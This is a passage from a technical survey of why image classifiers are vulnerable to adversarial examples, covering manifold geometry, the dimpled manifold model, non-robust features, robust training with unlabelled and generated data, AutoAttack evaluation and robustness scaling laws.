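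Let $r$ be the shortest distance from the data to the decision axis. The class manifolds are then at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier that uses the decision axis as its boundary is correct throughout every tube of radius less than $r$.

The decision axis depends on the measure of distance. For the two spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the $L_2$ axis is the sphere of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 from both. Under $L_\infty$, a growing ball is a cube, whose corners reach the outer sphere much sooner. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the $L_\infty$ axis comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere in $L_2$ distance. A network that resists $L_\infty$ perturbations as well as possible is therefore exposed to some short $L_2$ perturbations, even if it has not overfitted.

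Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then asked how many examples guarantee robustness. Suppose every point of a class manifold has a training example of its own class within a distance $s$. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is then correct throughout the tube of radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$s \le 2(r - \varepsilon)$$

An input in the tube is at most $\varepsilon$ from its own manifold and so at most $\varepsilon + s$ from a correctly labeled training example. Every example of another class is at least $2r - \varepsilon$ away. The correctly labeled example is closer if $\varepsilon + s \le 2r - \varepsilon$, which rearranges to the condition above.

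Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the nearest-neighbour condition with the one for an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees correct answers only within a distance $r$ of each training example. This training needs $s \le r - \varepsilon$, so the examples must be twice as dense in every direction along the manifold. For two flat parallel sheets, they proved that it needs at least $2^{d/2}$ times as many examples, or about 33,000 times as many when $d = 30$. The nearest-neighbour condition is hardly practical either, since the number of examples it requires also grows exponentially with $d$.

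### Balls that miss most of the tube

Adversarial training directly controls the classifier only inside balls around the training examples, which don't fill the whole tube around the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of examples, the share of the tube covered by the balls approaches zero as the codimension grows.

The calculation is short for a flat sheet with $d = 2$. Place the training examples on a square grid with spacing $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. The centre of each square is then exactly $\varepsilon$ from its corners, so balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the entire sheet. There is one example for each area of $2\varepsilon^2$. Write $V_n$ for the volume of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions. The part of the tube around that area has a volume of $2\varepsilon^2 V_{D-2}$, and a standard formula gives $V_D = (2\pi\varepsilon^2/D)\,V_{D-2}$.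 Even if the balls did not overlap at all, they would cover at most

$$\frac{V_D}{2\varepsilon^2\,V_{D-2}} = \frac{\pi}{D}$$

of the tube. This is 31% for $D = 10$, 3.1% for $D = 100$ and 0.1% for $D = 3{,}072$.

The share is so small because most of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer surface. With $D = 3{,}072$, more than half of the volume is over $0.9997\varepsilon$ from the sheet. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ reaches that far from the sheet only within about $0.025\varepsilon$ of the point directly above its centre.

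However, a classifier that is right inside the balls can also be right between them. In the earlier example, the score $u$ with $c = 0$ is right throughout both tubes, even with only two training points. The covering argument therefore shows that correct answers near the training examples don't guarantee robustness, but it doesn't explain why a network would learn a bad boundary in the gaps.

### Tests on circles and squares

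Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found in experiments that networks learned decision boundaries too close to the data. They trained networks on two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 apart, using 450 examples spaced so that balls of radius 1 around them covered both squares. Even after adversarial training with $L_2$ perturbations of up to 1, attacks succeeded with perturbations well below 1, and smaller perturbations were enough as the codimension grew. Training on 6,498 examples helped, but the network still did worse than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450, which made no errors.

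The advantage of nearest neighbours was less clear on MNIST. An attack targeting an adversarially trained network changed pixels by up to 0.5 and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier still got 78% of the same images right. But an attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled that classifier and not the network.

They also trained ordinary networks on two concentric circles and measured the angle between each adversarial perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column of the table gives the share that random directions would produce.

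| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At high codimension the angles are almost no evidence that classifiers are exposed off the manifold, because random directions are about as perpendicular to it as the adversarial perturbations are. At low codimension the perturbations clearly tend to point off the circle, but a perturbation can do that by moving straight towards the other circle, and even a perfect classifier has a boundary between the two. The better evidence is that the networks became easier to fool as the codimension increased, although the distance between the circles stayed the same.

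### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a way training could produce such boundaries. The image manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered over it. In the dimpled model, the boundary between the classes is almost parallel to the sheet and very close to it, rather than the vertical wall one might expect. It passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. Unlike a tilted flat boundary, it bends around individual groups of images.

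The model divides training into two phases. In the clinging phase, the boundary moves towards the manifold. If it starts above a region that contains both cat and guacamole images, the network classifies every image there as guacamole. The misclassified cat images pull the boundary down, while the guacamole images have little effect because they are already classified correctly. If the boundary starts below the region, the guacamole images pull it up. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bumps that put each image on its correct side.

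Shamir and colleagues also expect the network's output to change steeply with height above the manifold, because this makes the labels easier to fit. For example, let the score for "cat" be $c(v - h)$, where $v$ is an image's height and $h$ is the height of the boundary there. A cat on the manifold has $v = 0$, so a score of 5, or 99.3% confidence, requires a dimple of depth $5/c$. With $c = 10$ the depth is 0.5, and with $c = 100$ it is 0.05. A steeper slope lets the boundary bend more gently between neighbouring cats and guacamole, but it also shortens the distance an attacker has to move the cat, which equals the depth of the dimple.

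This would explain why the perturbations are so small. It would also explain why they don't look like the other class, since the shortest path across the boundary is perpendicular to the manifold rather than towards images of that class. A perturbation perpendicular to the manifold typically changes many pixels slightly, so it looks like noise. Shamir and colleagues add in an appendix that $L_\infty$ attacks usually change background pixels as much as important ones, which also makes the perturbations look like noise. Their $L_2$ perturbations followed the outline of the object.

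They observed both phases directly in small experiments, with data on a line in a plane and on a plane in three dimensions. The boundary of a network with 4,000 hidden units approached the data within a few epochs, then developed dimples. Nobody can draw the boundary for CIFAR-10, so they tracked its average distance from the test images. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, which fits the clinging phase, but a flat boundary that moved closer or tilted could produce the same curve.

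### Distances on natural images

To test the model on natural images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders and treated it as flat near each image. They restricted an $L_2$ attack to directions along this surface or perpendicular to it. The table gives the average length they reported for perturbations that changed the classifier's answer.

| Data | Manifold dimensions | Unrestricted | Off the manifold | Along the manifold | Along ÷ unrestricted | Ratio for a random gradient |
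|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Restricting the attack to directions off the manifold barely lengthened the perturbations needed, while restricting it to the manifold made them four to six times as long. The last column gives the ratio expected if the classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction. A fraction $d/D$ of the gradient's squared length would then lie along the manifold, so an attacker confined to the manifold would have to move about $\sqrt{D/d}$ times as far. The measured ratio is higher than this only on CIFAR-10.

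Shamir and colleagues made a similar comparison for the direction of unrestricted perturbations and got the same result. The perturbations were more perpendicular than random ones on CIFAR-10 and less so on the other two datasets. For MNIST, they suggest this may be because a linear classifier can already separate the digits well.

A classifier whose gradient is no better aligned with the manifold than a random direction is still badly exposed, since about 96–98% of the gradient's squared length lies in directions off the manifold. The measurements therefore support the view that these directions matter because there are so many of them, but give little support to the more specific claim that training makes the slope especially steep there.

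The autoencoders also approximated the manifold only roughly. By both of the paper's measures of reconstruction error, their versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images were further from the originals than the adversarial examples were.

### Weights that training never changes

Gradient descent changes the coefficient $c$ in the score $u + cv$ by an amount proportional to $v$, so if $v$ is 0 for every training example, $c$ keeps its starting value. Unlike the support vector machines in Tanay and Griffin's experiments, a neural network starts with random weights in every direction, including those in which the training data are always 0.

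Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this observation into a theorem. They assumed that the data lie on a flat $d$-dimensional surface through the origin and studied the network

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\, w_i^{\top}x)$$

The predicted class is the sign of $N(x)$. Each $a_i$ is fixed at random as $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, and training changes only the weights $w_i$, which start as random normal vectors with a variance of $1/D$ per entry. Every update to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs. Since all the training inputs lie on the surface, the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the surface never changes.

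Let $g = D - d$ be the codimension, and let $x$ be any point on the surface at which $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active, meaning that $w_i^{\top}x$ is not negative. According to the theorem, the perpendicular part of the gradient at $x$ satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla_{\!\perp} N(x) \rVert \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,g}{2\,m\,D}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-g/16}$. The reasoning is simple. The gradient is the sum of $a_i w_i$ over the active neurons. In each of the $g$ perpendicular directions, this is a sum of $k$ independent random numbers with variance $1/(mD)$, so the expected squared length is $kg/(mD)$. The theorem guarantees at least half of that.

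With half the neurons active, $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 30$, the typical length is 0.70. If the network stayed linear throughout, an output of 3 would fall to zero after a perpendicular step of about 4.3. That step is short compared with the image, which has a length of about 28 if its pixel values are around one half, but it is far longer than the 0.30 that Shamir and colleagues measured for a deeper network on CIFAR-10. The leftover weights of a two-layer network are therefore too small to explain real attacks on their own.

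A large gradient doesn't guarantee that the class changes, because the network is nonlinear. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that a single perpendicular direction, with the right sign and length, changes the predicted class of any given point on the surface with high probability. The result requires $g \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2D)$, which limits it to networks with at most eight hidden neurons for images with 3,072 values and $d = 30$. They describe this condition as a limitation of the proof technique.

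The theory suggests two remedies:

- **Smaller starting weights.** If the initial standard deviation is $1/(\sqrt{2}D)$ instead of $1/\sqrt{D}$, the perpendicular gradient is at most $1/\sqrt{D}$ with high probability. For $D = 3{,}072$, this makes the starting weights 78 times smaller and limits the gradient to 0.018.
- **$L_2$ regularisation.** A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ multiplies the perpendicular weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, it takes about 43,600 steps to shrink them by the same factor of 78.

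The ambient penalty in manifold regularization also removed the freedom in $c$. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, with MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. The distance to the decision boundary increased for perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed for attacks along the data.

Real images lie only approximately in a linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, with the remaining 5% spread over the other directions. Training can therefore change the weights in those other directions, though slowly. Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem.

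### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, objected that leftover weights stop mattering if training continues indefinitely, because the trained parts of the weights grow without limit while the perpendicular parts stay the same size. The output also grows, so an attacker has to move the input further to reverse the output.

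This is correct in the limit but may not help much in practice. Both papers use the logistic loss, whose slope shrinks roughly like $e^{-q}$, where $q$ is the score of the correct answer. Raising the score from 10 to 20 would take about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as long as reaching 10. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialisation remains a factor in finite training, but they don't consider it the main cause.

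In their own model, the data form $k$ clusters with $d$ intrinsic dimensions. The whole of each cluster is shifted by a random offset, which has a standard deviation of $\tau$ in each of the $D$ directions. Let $c$ now be the smaller class's share of the clusters. For a two-layer network at the end of training, they proved that an off-manifold perturbation $\delta$ that changes the answer exists with high probability, and that its size is at most of the order

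$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \sim \frac{d}{c\,\tau\sqrt{k\,g}}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \sim \frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}$$

Their assumptions limit $\tau^2$ to the order of $d/D$. At that limit, the $L_2$ bound levels off as the codimension grows and the $L_\infty$ bound goes to zero. The $L_\infty$ bound shrinks partly because a perturbation of fixed $L_2$ length needs a smaller change per pixel when there are more pixels.

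Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits to increase the gap between the ambient dimension $D$ and the manifold's dimension without adding information. A border three pixels wide raises $D$ from 784 to 1,156. As the border grew wider, attacks succeeded with smaller $L_2$ perturbations, until the required size levelled off. A defender can easily repair this particular weakness by repainting the border grey, which projects the image exactly onto the manifold in those directions.

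They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. Estimates of $d$ hardly changed with resolution, but the networks were easier to fool on larger images at the same $L_\infty$ limit. That limit allows perturbations five times as long in $L_2$ at 320 pixels as at 64. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers had not become easier to fool when the images were enlarged, so these networks evidently made poorer use of the additional pixels.

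In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, the remedies that Melamed and colleagues proposed, smaller starting weights and regularisation, hardly reduced the vulnerability off the manifold. The disagreement arises because each cluster in the data has a single label and a single offset, shared by its training and test points, so the offsets predict the class. Training builds up weights in those directions because they are useful, which makes the model similar to a rival explanation.

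### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that classifiers are sensitive to small perturbations because small patterns in natural images help to identify the class. In the running example, $v$ would then be, say, 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, instead of always 0. A large $c$ would be a reasonable way to use this information, but an attacker could change $v$ from one class's value to the other's with a perturbation of only 0.04.

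They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if it remains so under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

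A non-robust feature is useful on natural inputs but not on adversarially perturbed ones. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage networks from using such features. Adversarial examples would also transfer between networks, because networks trained on the same task would learn many of the same features.

The best-known evidence is an experiment with labels that look wrong:

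1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class, and relabel it as that class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images only, then test it on the original, unperturbed test set.

A training image in step 4 might look to a person like an obvious dog but be labelled "cat". The new network still classified the unperturbed test images with good accuracy. When the targets are random, the visible content has almost no relation to the labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. The test is harder when the targets follow a fixed rule. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call an unperturbed image of a dog a cat, so the perturbations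 have to outweigh the shapes for the network to classify it correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in natural images of the target class. In a related experiment, they built training images that kept only the features used by a given network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that classifiers trained on such images reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the given network was adversarially trained and 82% when it was trained normally. Ilyas and colleagues found that only the images based on the adversarially trained network produced a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues later found that this classifier's robustness was limited under AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks.

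### A geometric reading of the same experiment

Shamir and colleagues explained the mislabelled images without appealing to features. Suppose the first network's boundary lies a distance $\varepsilon$ below the cats and $\varepsilon$ above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down by $2\varepsilon$ and the guacamole up by $2\varepsilon$, and the labels are swapped. In their account, the new network's boundary first clings to this displaced surface, then moves back by $\varepsilon$ to fit the new labels, ending $\varepsilon$ below the original cats and $\varepsilon$ above the original guacamole. This is almost exactly where the first boundary was, so the new network classifies the original images correctly.

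The labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. Every image labelled "cat" is now at a height of $2\varepsilon$ and every image labelled "guacamole" at $-2\varepsilon$, so a flat boundary at height 0 would separate them perfectly. The original images would then lie on the boundary, and the network could only guess. The explanation works only if the boundary first follows the displaced surface and then stops about halfway back. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation assumes instead that the natural images differ slightly in the directions of the perturbations.

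Shamir and colleagues wrote that the two explanations need not contradict each other, and associated the directions off the manifold with non-robust features. The terms are not equivalent, though, because non-robust features help to predict the class, which a direction can't do if the data don't vary in it at all.

### Which evidence would separate the explanations

Non-robust features can't be the only cause. Networks trained on data that lies on circles or flat sheets have adversarial examples in directions that contain no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. A network trained on those examples therefore doesn't learn to classify natural images.

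Directions with no information can't easily be the only cause either, because adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on different images. If the sensitivity came from leftover starting weights, two networks that started from different random weights should be sensitive in unrelated directions. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model and hope that the shared shape of the manifold will help explain it.

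A more direct test would repeat the experiment with mislabelled images on artificial images with a known manifold, such as the FONTS letters, after checking that the perturbations move images off it. The original test images would then contain no off-manifold patterns. If the new network still classified them well, the geometric explanation would gain support. If it did no better than chance, its success on photographs would more likely depend on faint patterns in them.

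The explanations also differ about adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues expect it to make a network use different features, while Shamir and colleagues expect much the same boundary with deeper dimples and sharper turns. Measurements from 2026 show that the training moves the boundary further from the images, as both groups would predict, but also flattens it. The flattening is hard to reconcile with sharper turns unless the turns lie between the places measured.

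Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should be called features. They trained networks without labels on images restricted to robust or non-robust features, for example by having the network fill in hidden parts of an image or remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across four training methods was 79% for robust features and 31% for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 65% with ordinary labelled training but only 14% with a diffusion model.

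Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is a fair objection to calling them generally useful, but Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature as one that helps predict the label. Learning a pattern that barely affects the pixels does little to help a network restore images, even if the pattern predicts the class perfectly. We would therefore expect the same result if non-robust features lie in directions of low variance.

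Attempts to remove the extra dimensions also suggest that directions without any variation are not the main problem. If they were, reducing images to their directions of highest variance before training should make classifiers much more robust. In their later paper on low-variance features, Haldar and colleagues cite experiments in which such reductions did not bring the expected improvement. These experiments aren't conclusive, because the reduction projects images onto a flat surface, which only loosely approximates a curved manifold. But they led Haldar and colleagues to attribute the vulnerability to low-variance features instead.

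## Robust training with unlabelled and generated data, 2018–2026

A defender can train a classifier directly against attacks without knowing what makes it vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the main obstacle is overfitting. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones. They suspected that the dataset was too small and asked how many more examples robust classification needs than ordinary classification.

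### Why robustness takes more examples

In their main model, an input of class $y = \pm 1$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $D$ directions, where $\mu$ has length $\sqrt{D}$. The learner averages its $n$ labelled examples into a list of weights $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$ and predicts the sign of $w^{\top}x$. If $\sigma$ is at most a certain constant times $D^{1/4}$, a single example is enough for an error rate of 1%. For the same error rate under $L_\infty$ perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, the rule needs a number of examples of the order of

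$$n \sim \varepsilon^2\sqrt{D}$$

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that when $\sigma$ is of the order of $D^{1/4}$, any algorithm needs at least about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{D}/\log D$ examples to do better than guessing.

The weights are $\mu$ plus noise from the training examples. This noise does little harm on a random input, but an attacker can make its effects add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

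Suppose every entry of $\mu$ is 1 or −1, $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and $\sigma$ is chosen so that one example gives an ordinary error of about 1%. With $D = 3{,}072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the robust error is about 48% after one example and below 1% after five. With a million dimensions, the robust error is almost 100% after one example, and reducing it to 1% takes about 28 examples. The gap grows without limit as the dimension increases, but it is modest in this example at the size of a CIFAR-10 image, so the theorem alone doesn't show that 50,000 photographs are too few.

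The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is exactly 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to the nearer of 1 and −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. Rounding works as a projection defence here because the defender knows exactly which inputs are possible. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

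### Labels from an ordinary classifier

Two groups realised in 2019 that the additional examples might not need labels. A classifier's stability around an image doesn't depend on the image's label, and the existing labels already suffice for an accurate, if fragile, classifier. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, called their method robust self-training:

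1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network robustly on both sets.

The last step used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a stability penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is the same as in virtual adversarial training, except that TRADES uses several gradient steps to search for the worst perturbation.

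In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training removes the need for extra labelled examples. Let $n_0$ be roughly the number of labelled examples needed for ordinary accuracy. With labelled data alone, a robust error of at most 0.1% takes $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{D/n_0}$ times as many examples. With self-training, it takes $n_0$ labelled examples and $288\varepsilon^2\sqrt{D/n_0}$ times as many unlabelled ones. In these guarantees, 72 unlabelled examples replace one labelled example, regardless of the dimension. The proof holds even if the first classifier labels only 58% of the examples correctly, because the average still points towards $\mu$ and the noise fades as examples accumulate. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently proposed nearly the same method and proved that one labelled example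 can be enough.

Neither theorem uses a manifold, since both classes spread out in all $D$ directions. Unlabelled data help because of a strong form of the cluster assumption, in which each class is a single round cloud and the unlabelled examples come from the same two clouds. The centres of the clouds determine a good robust boundary, and every example helps to locate them. This agrees with Lafferty and Wasserman's finding that unlabelled data improve learning rates when the labels are closely tied to the density of the data. If half of the unlabelled examples are instead irrelevant noise, Carmon and colleagues' guarantee requires twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total.

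The 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. A classifier picked out images that seemed to belong to the ten classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with attacks of up to 8/255.

| Training | Unperturbed images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 55.4 |
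| Robust self-training | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary self-training on the same images | 96.4 | 0 |

The last row shows that additional images do not protect a model against attacks unless it is trained robustly. On photographed house numbers, Carmon and colleagues found that adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0%. With the true labels, the gain would have been only 0.4 points larger.

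Uesato and colleagues found that the method still helped when the first classifier mislabelled 48% of the images. They concluded that the extra images mainly teach the network to be stable rather than to tell the classes apart. Their gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller under a stronger attack. With 200,000 web images, accuracy rose from 52.6% for TRADES to 53.4% for a network of the same design, and reached 56.3% only with a much deeper network. With 500,000 images, accuracy fell to 49.0%. They attributed the drop to the larger set containing more images from outside the ten classes.

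### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The figures of 62.5% and 56.3% aren't comparable, because the two groups used different attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning for each defence. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network withstands all four of the test's attacks.

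Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent. They start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and then continue from the best point found so far. One of them also replaces the cross-entropy with a loss based on

$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, this equals −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten changes nothing, so a network can't hide its gradient by inflating them. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth uses only the network's outputs, so it still works when gradients are useless.

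Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. For Carmon and colleagues' network, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 59.5%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but it doesn't replace an adaptive attack. *RobustBench* (2020) is the public leaderboard based on AutoAttack.

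### Manifold regularization for robustness

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the graph penalty of Belkin and colleagues to robustness. The original graph is almost useless on CIFAR-10, because the training images are so far apart that the weights between them practically vanish. Jin and Rinard therefore created two new points for each image, $x_i + \rho_i$ and $x_i - \rho_i$, where each entry of $\rho_i$ is randomly $+8/255$ or $-8/255$. Their graph has an edge between the two points in each pair and no others, so the penalty becomes proportional to

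$$\sum_i \lVert f(x_i + \rho_i) - f(x_i - \rho_i)\rVert^2$$

A second penalty applies when the two points activate different rectified linear units. It encourages the network to be a single linear function around each image.

The first penalty depends little on the manifold. If $f$ is a single score and nearly linear between the two points, the average of each term over the random signs is $4\varepsilon^2\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert^2$, which penalizes the slope equally in all $D$ directions. Like the ambient penalty in the original method, it pushes $c$ in the earlier score $u + cv$ towards zero. Jin and Rinard prove that their graph approximates the original one as the number of images grows, but recovering the slope along the manifold in this limit also requires the perturbations to shrink to zero.

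The network trained in 3 hours, compared with 80 for standard adversarial training. It classified 40.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under projected gradient descent with 20 steps and ten random starts, and 36.9% under an extended version of AutoAttack. Madry and colleagues' network had reached 45.8% under projected gradient descent, the weaker kind of attack. On unperturbed images, the new network's accuracy was 70.0%, 17 percentage points lower than theirs.

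Jin and Rinard also trained a much smaller network and used an exact method to prove that, for 21.0% of the test images, no perturbation within the limit could fool it. No future attack can lower that figure, so at least part of the effect is not due to gradient masking. Their own comparison includes methods with guarantees for up to 35% of images, although they call their result the state of the art.

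The four best networks in Croce and Hein's tests had all trained on extra unlabelled images. One suggested explanation is that these images cover the manifold more densely. This is plausible, but the Gaussian theorem predicts a similar benefit even without a manifold.

### Training on generated images

The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset was withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures, so researchers looked for another source of extra images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) combined altered copies of the training images with averaging of the network's weights over the course of training. Adding generated images brought robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 64.2%.

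In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used generative models trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then trained robustly on the real and generated images together. The table shows the effect of a million generated images on one network design. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

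| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Normal distribution fitted to each class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| Variational autoencoder (VDVAE) | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| GAN (BigGAN) | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| GAN (StyleGAN2) | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| Diffusion model (DDPM) | 3.2 | 60.7% |

A larger network trained with 100 million images from the diffusion model reached 66.1% robust accuracy, compared with 57.1% without those images. The best earlier network trained on additional real images reached 65.9%.

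The generated images contain no information that wasn't already in the training set. They can help because the generative model fills in the space between training images, where adversarial training otherwise exerts no direct control. Gowal and colleagues give three conditions that are sufficient if the robust network is large enough:

- The ordinary classifier labels all realistic images correctly.
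- The generator never produces an adversarial example for that classifier.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

Generated training data only needs to cover the class manifolds, whereas projection defences also needed a model that produced nothing outside them. Unrealistic images do little harm if the network has enough capacity to learn them too. This explains how samples from the fitted normal distributions could help. They are extremely blurry and can hardly lie on the manifold of photographs, yet they improved accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with a difference of about 0.4 points between identical training runs. Coverage may also explain why the diffusion model beat StyleGAN2 despite a slightly worse FID, since the diffusion samples were spread more evenly around the real images.

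The realism of the extra images matters more for small networks. When 99% of those images came from the fitted normal distributions and 1% resembled the test data, the largest network was 17 points more robust than the smallest. Another advantage over Defense-GAN is that the generator is used only during training. An attacker then faces an ordinary network with usable gradients, so standard tests are much more trustworthy.

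In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used almost the same procedure with a newer diffusion model that had a better FID. Robust accuracy was 65.5% with 1 million generated images, 67.9% with 5 million and 70.7% with 50 million, with longer training for the larger sets. Accuracy on unperturbed images also rose, from 92.0% to 93.3%. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes settings in which more training data makes robust models worse on unperturbed inputs.

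### The limits of scale

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could take this approach. They trained networks of eight sizes on generated sets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $n$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $n$ become.

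According to the fit, earlier networks were too large for the amount of training data they used. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, then reached 71.6%, beating Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million weights with the same training computation. The largest run reached 73.7%. But the fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

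To examine the remaining errors, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The people got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to where the fitted curve levels off.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, or one confident person, recognised its original class. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%.

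These 727 images are not adversarial examples by the usual definition, because their true class has changed or is no longer clear. They also suggest that a perturbation limit of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. If a perturbation within that limit can make people see a horse as another animal, the tubes around the two class manifolds overlap, so some errors are unavoidable.

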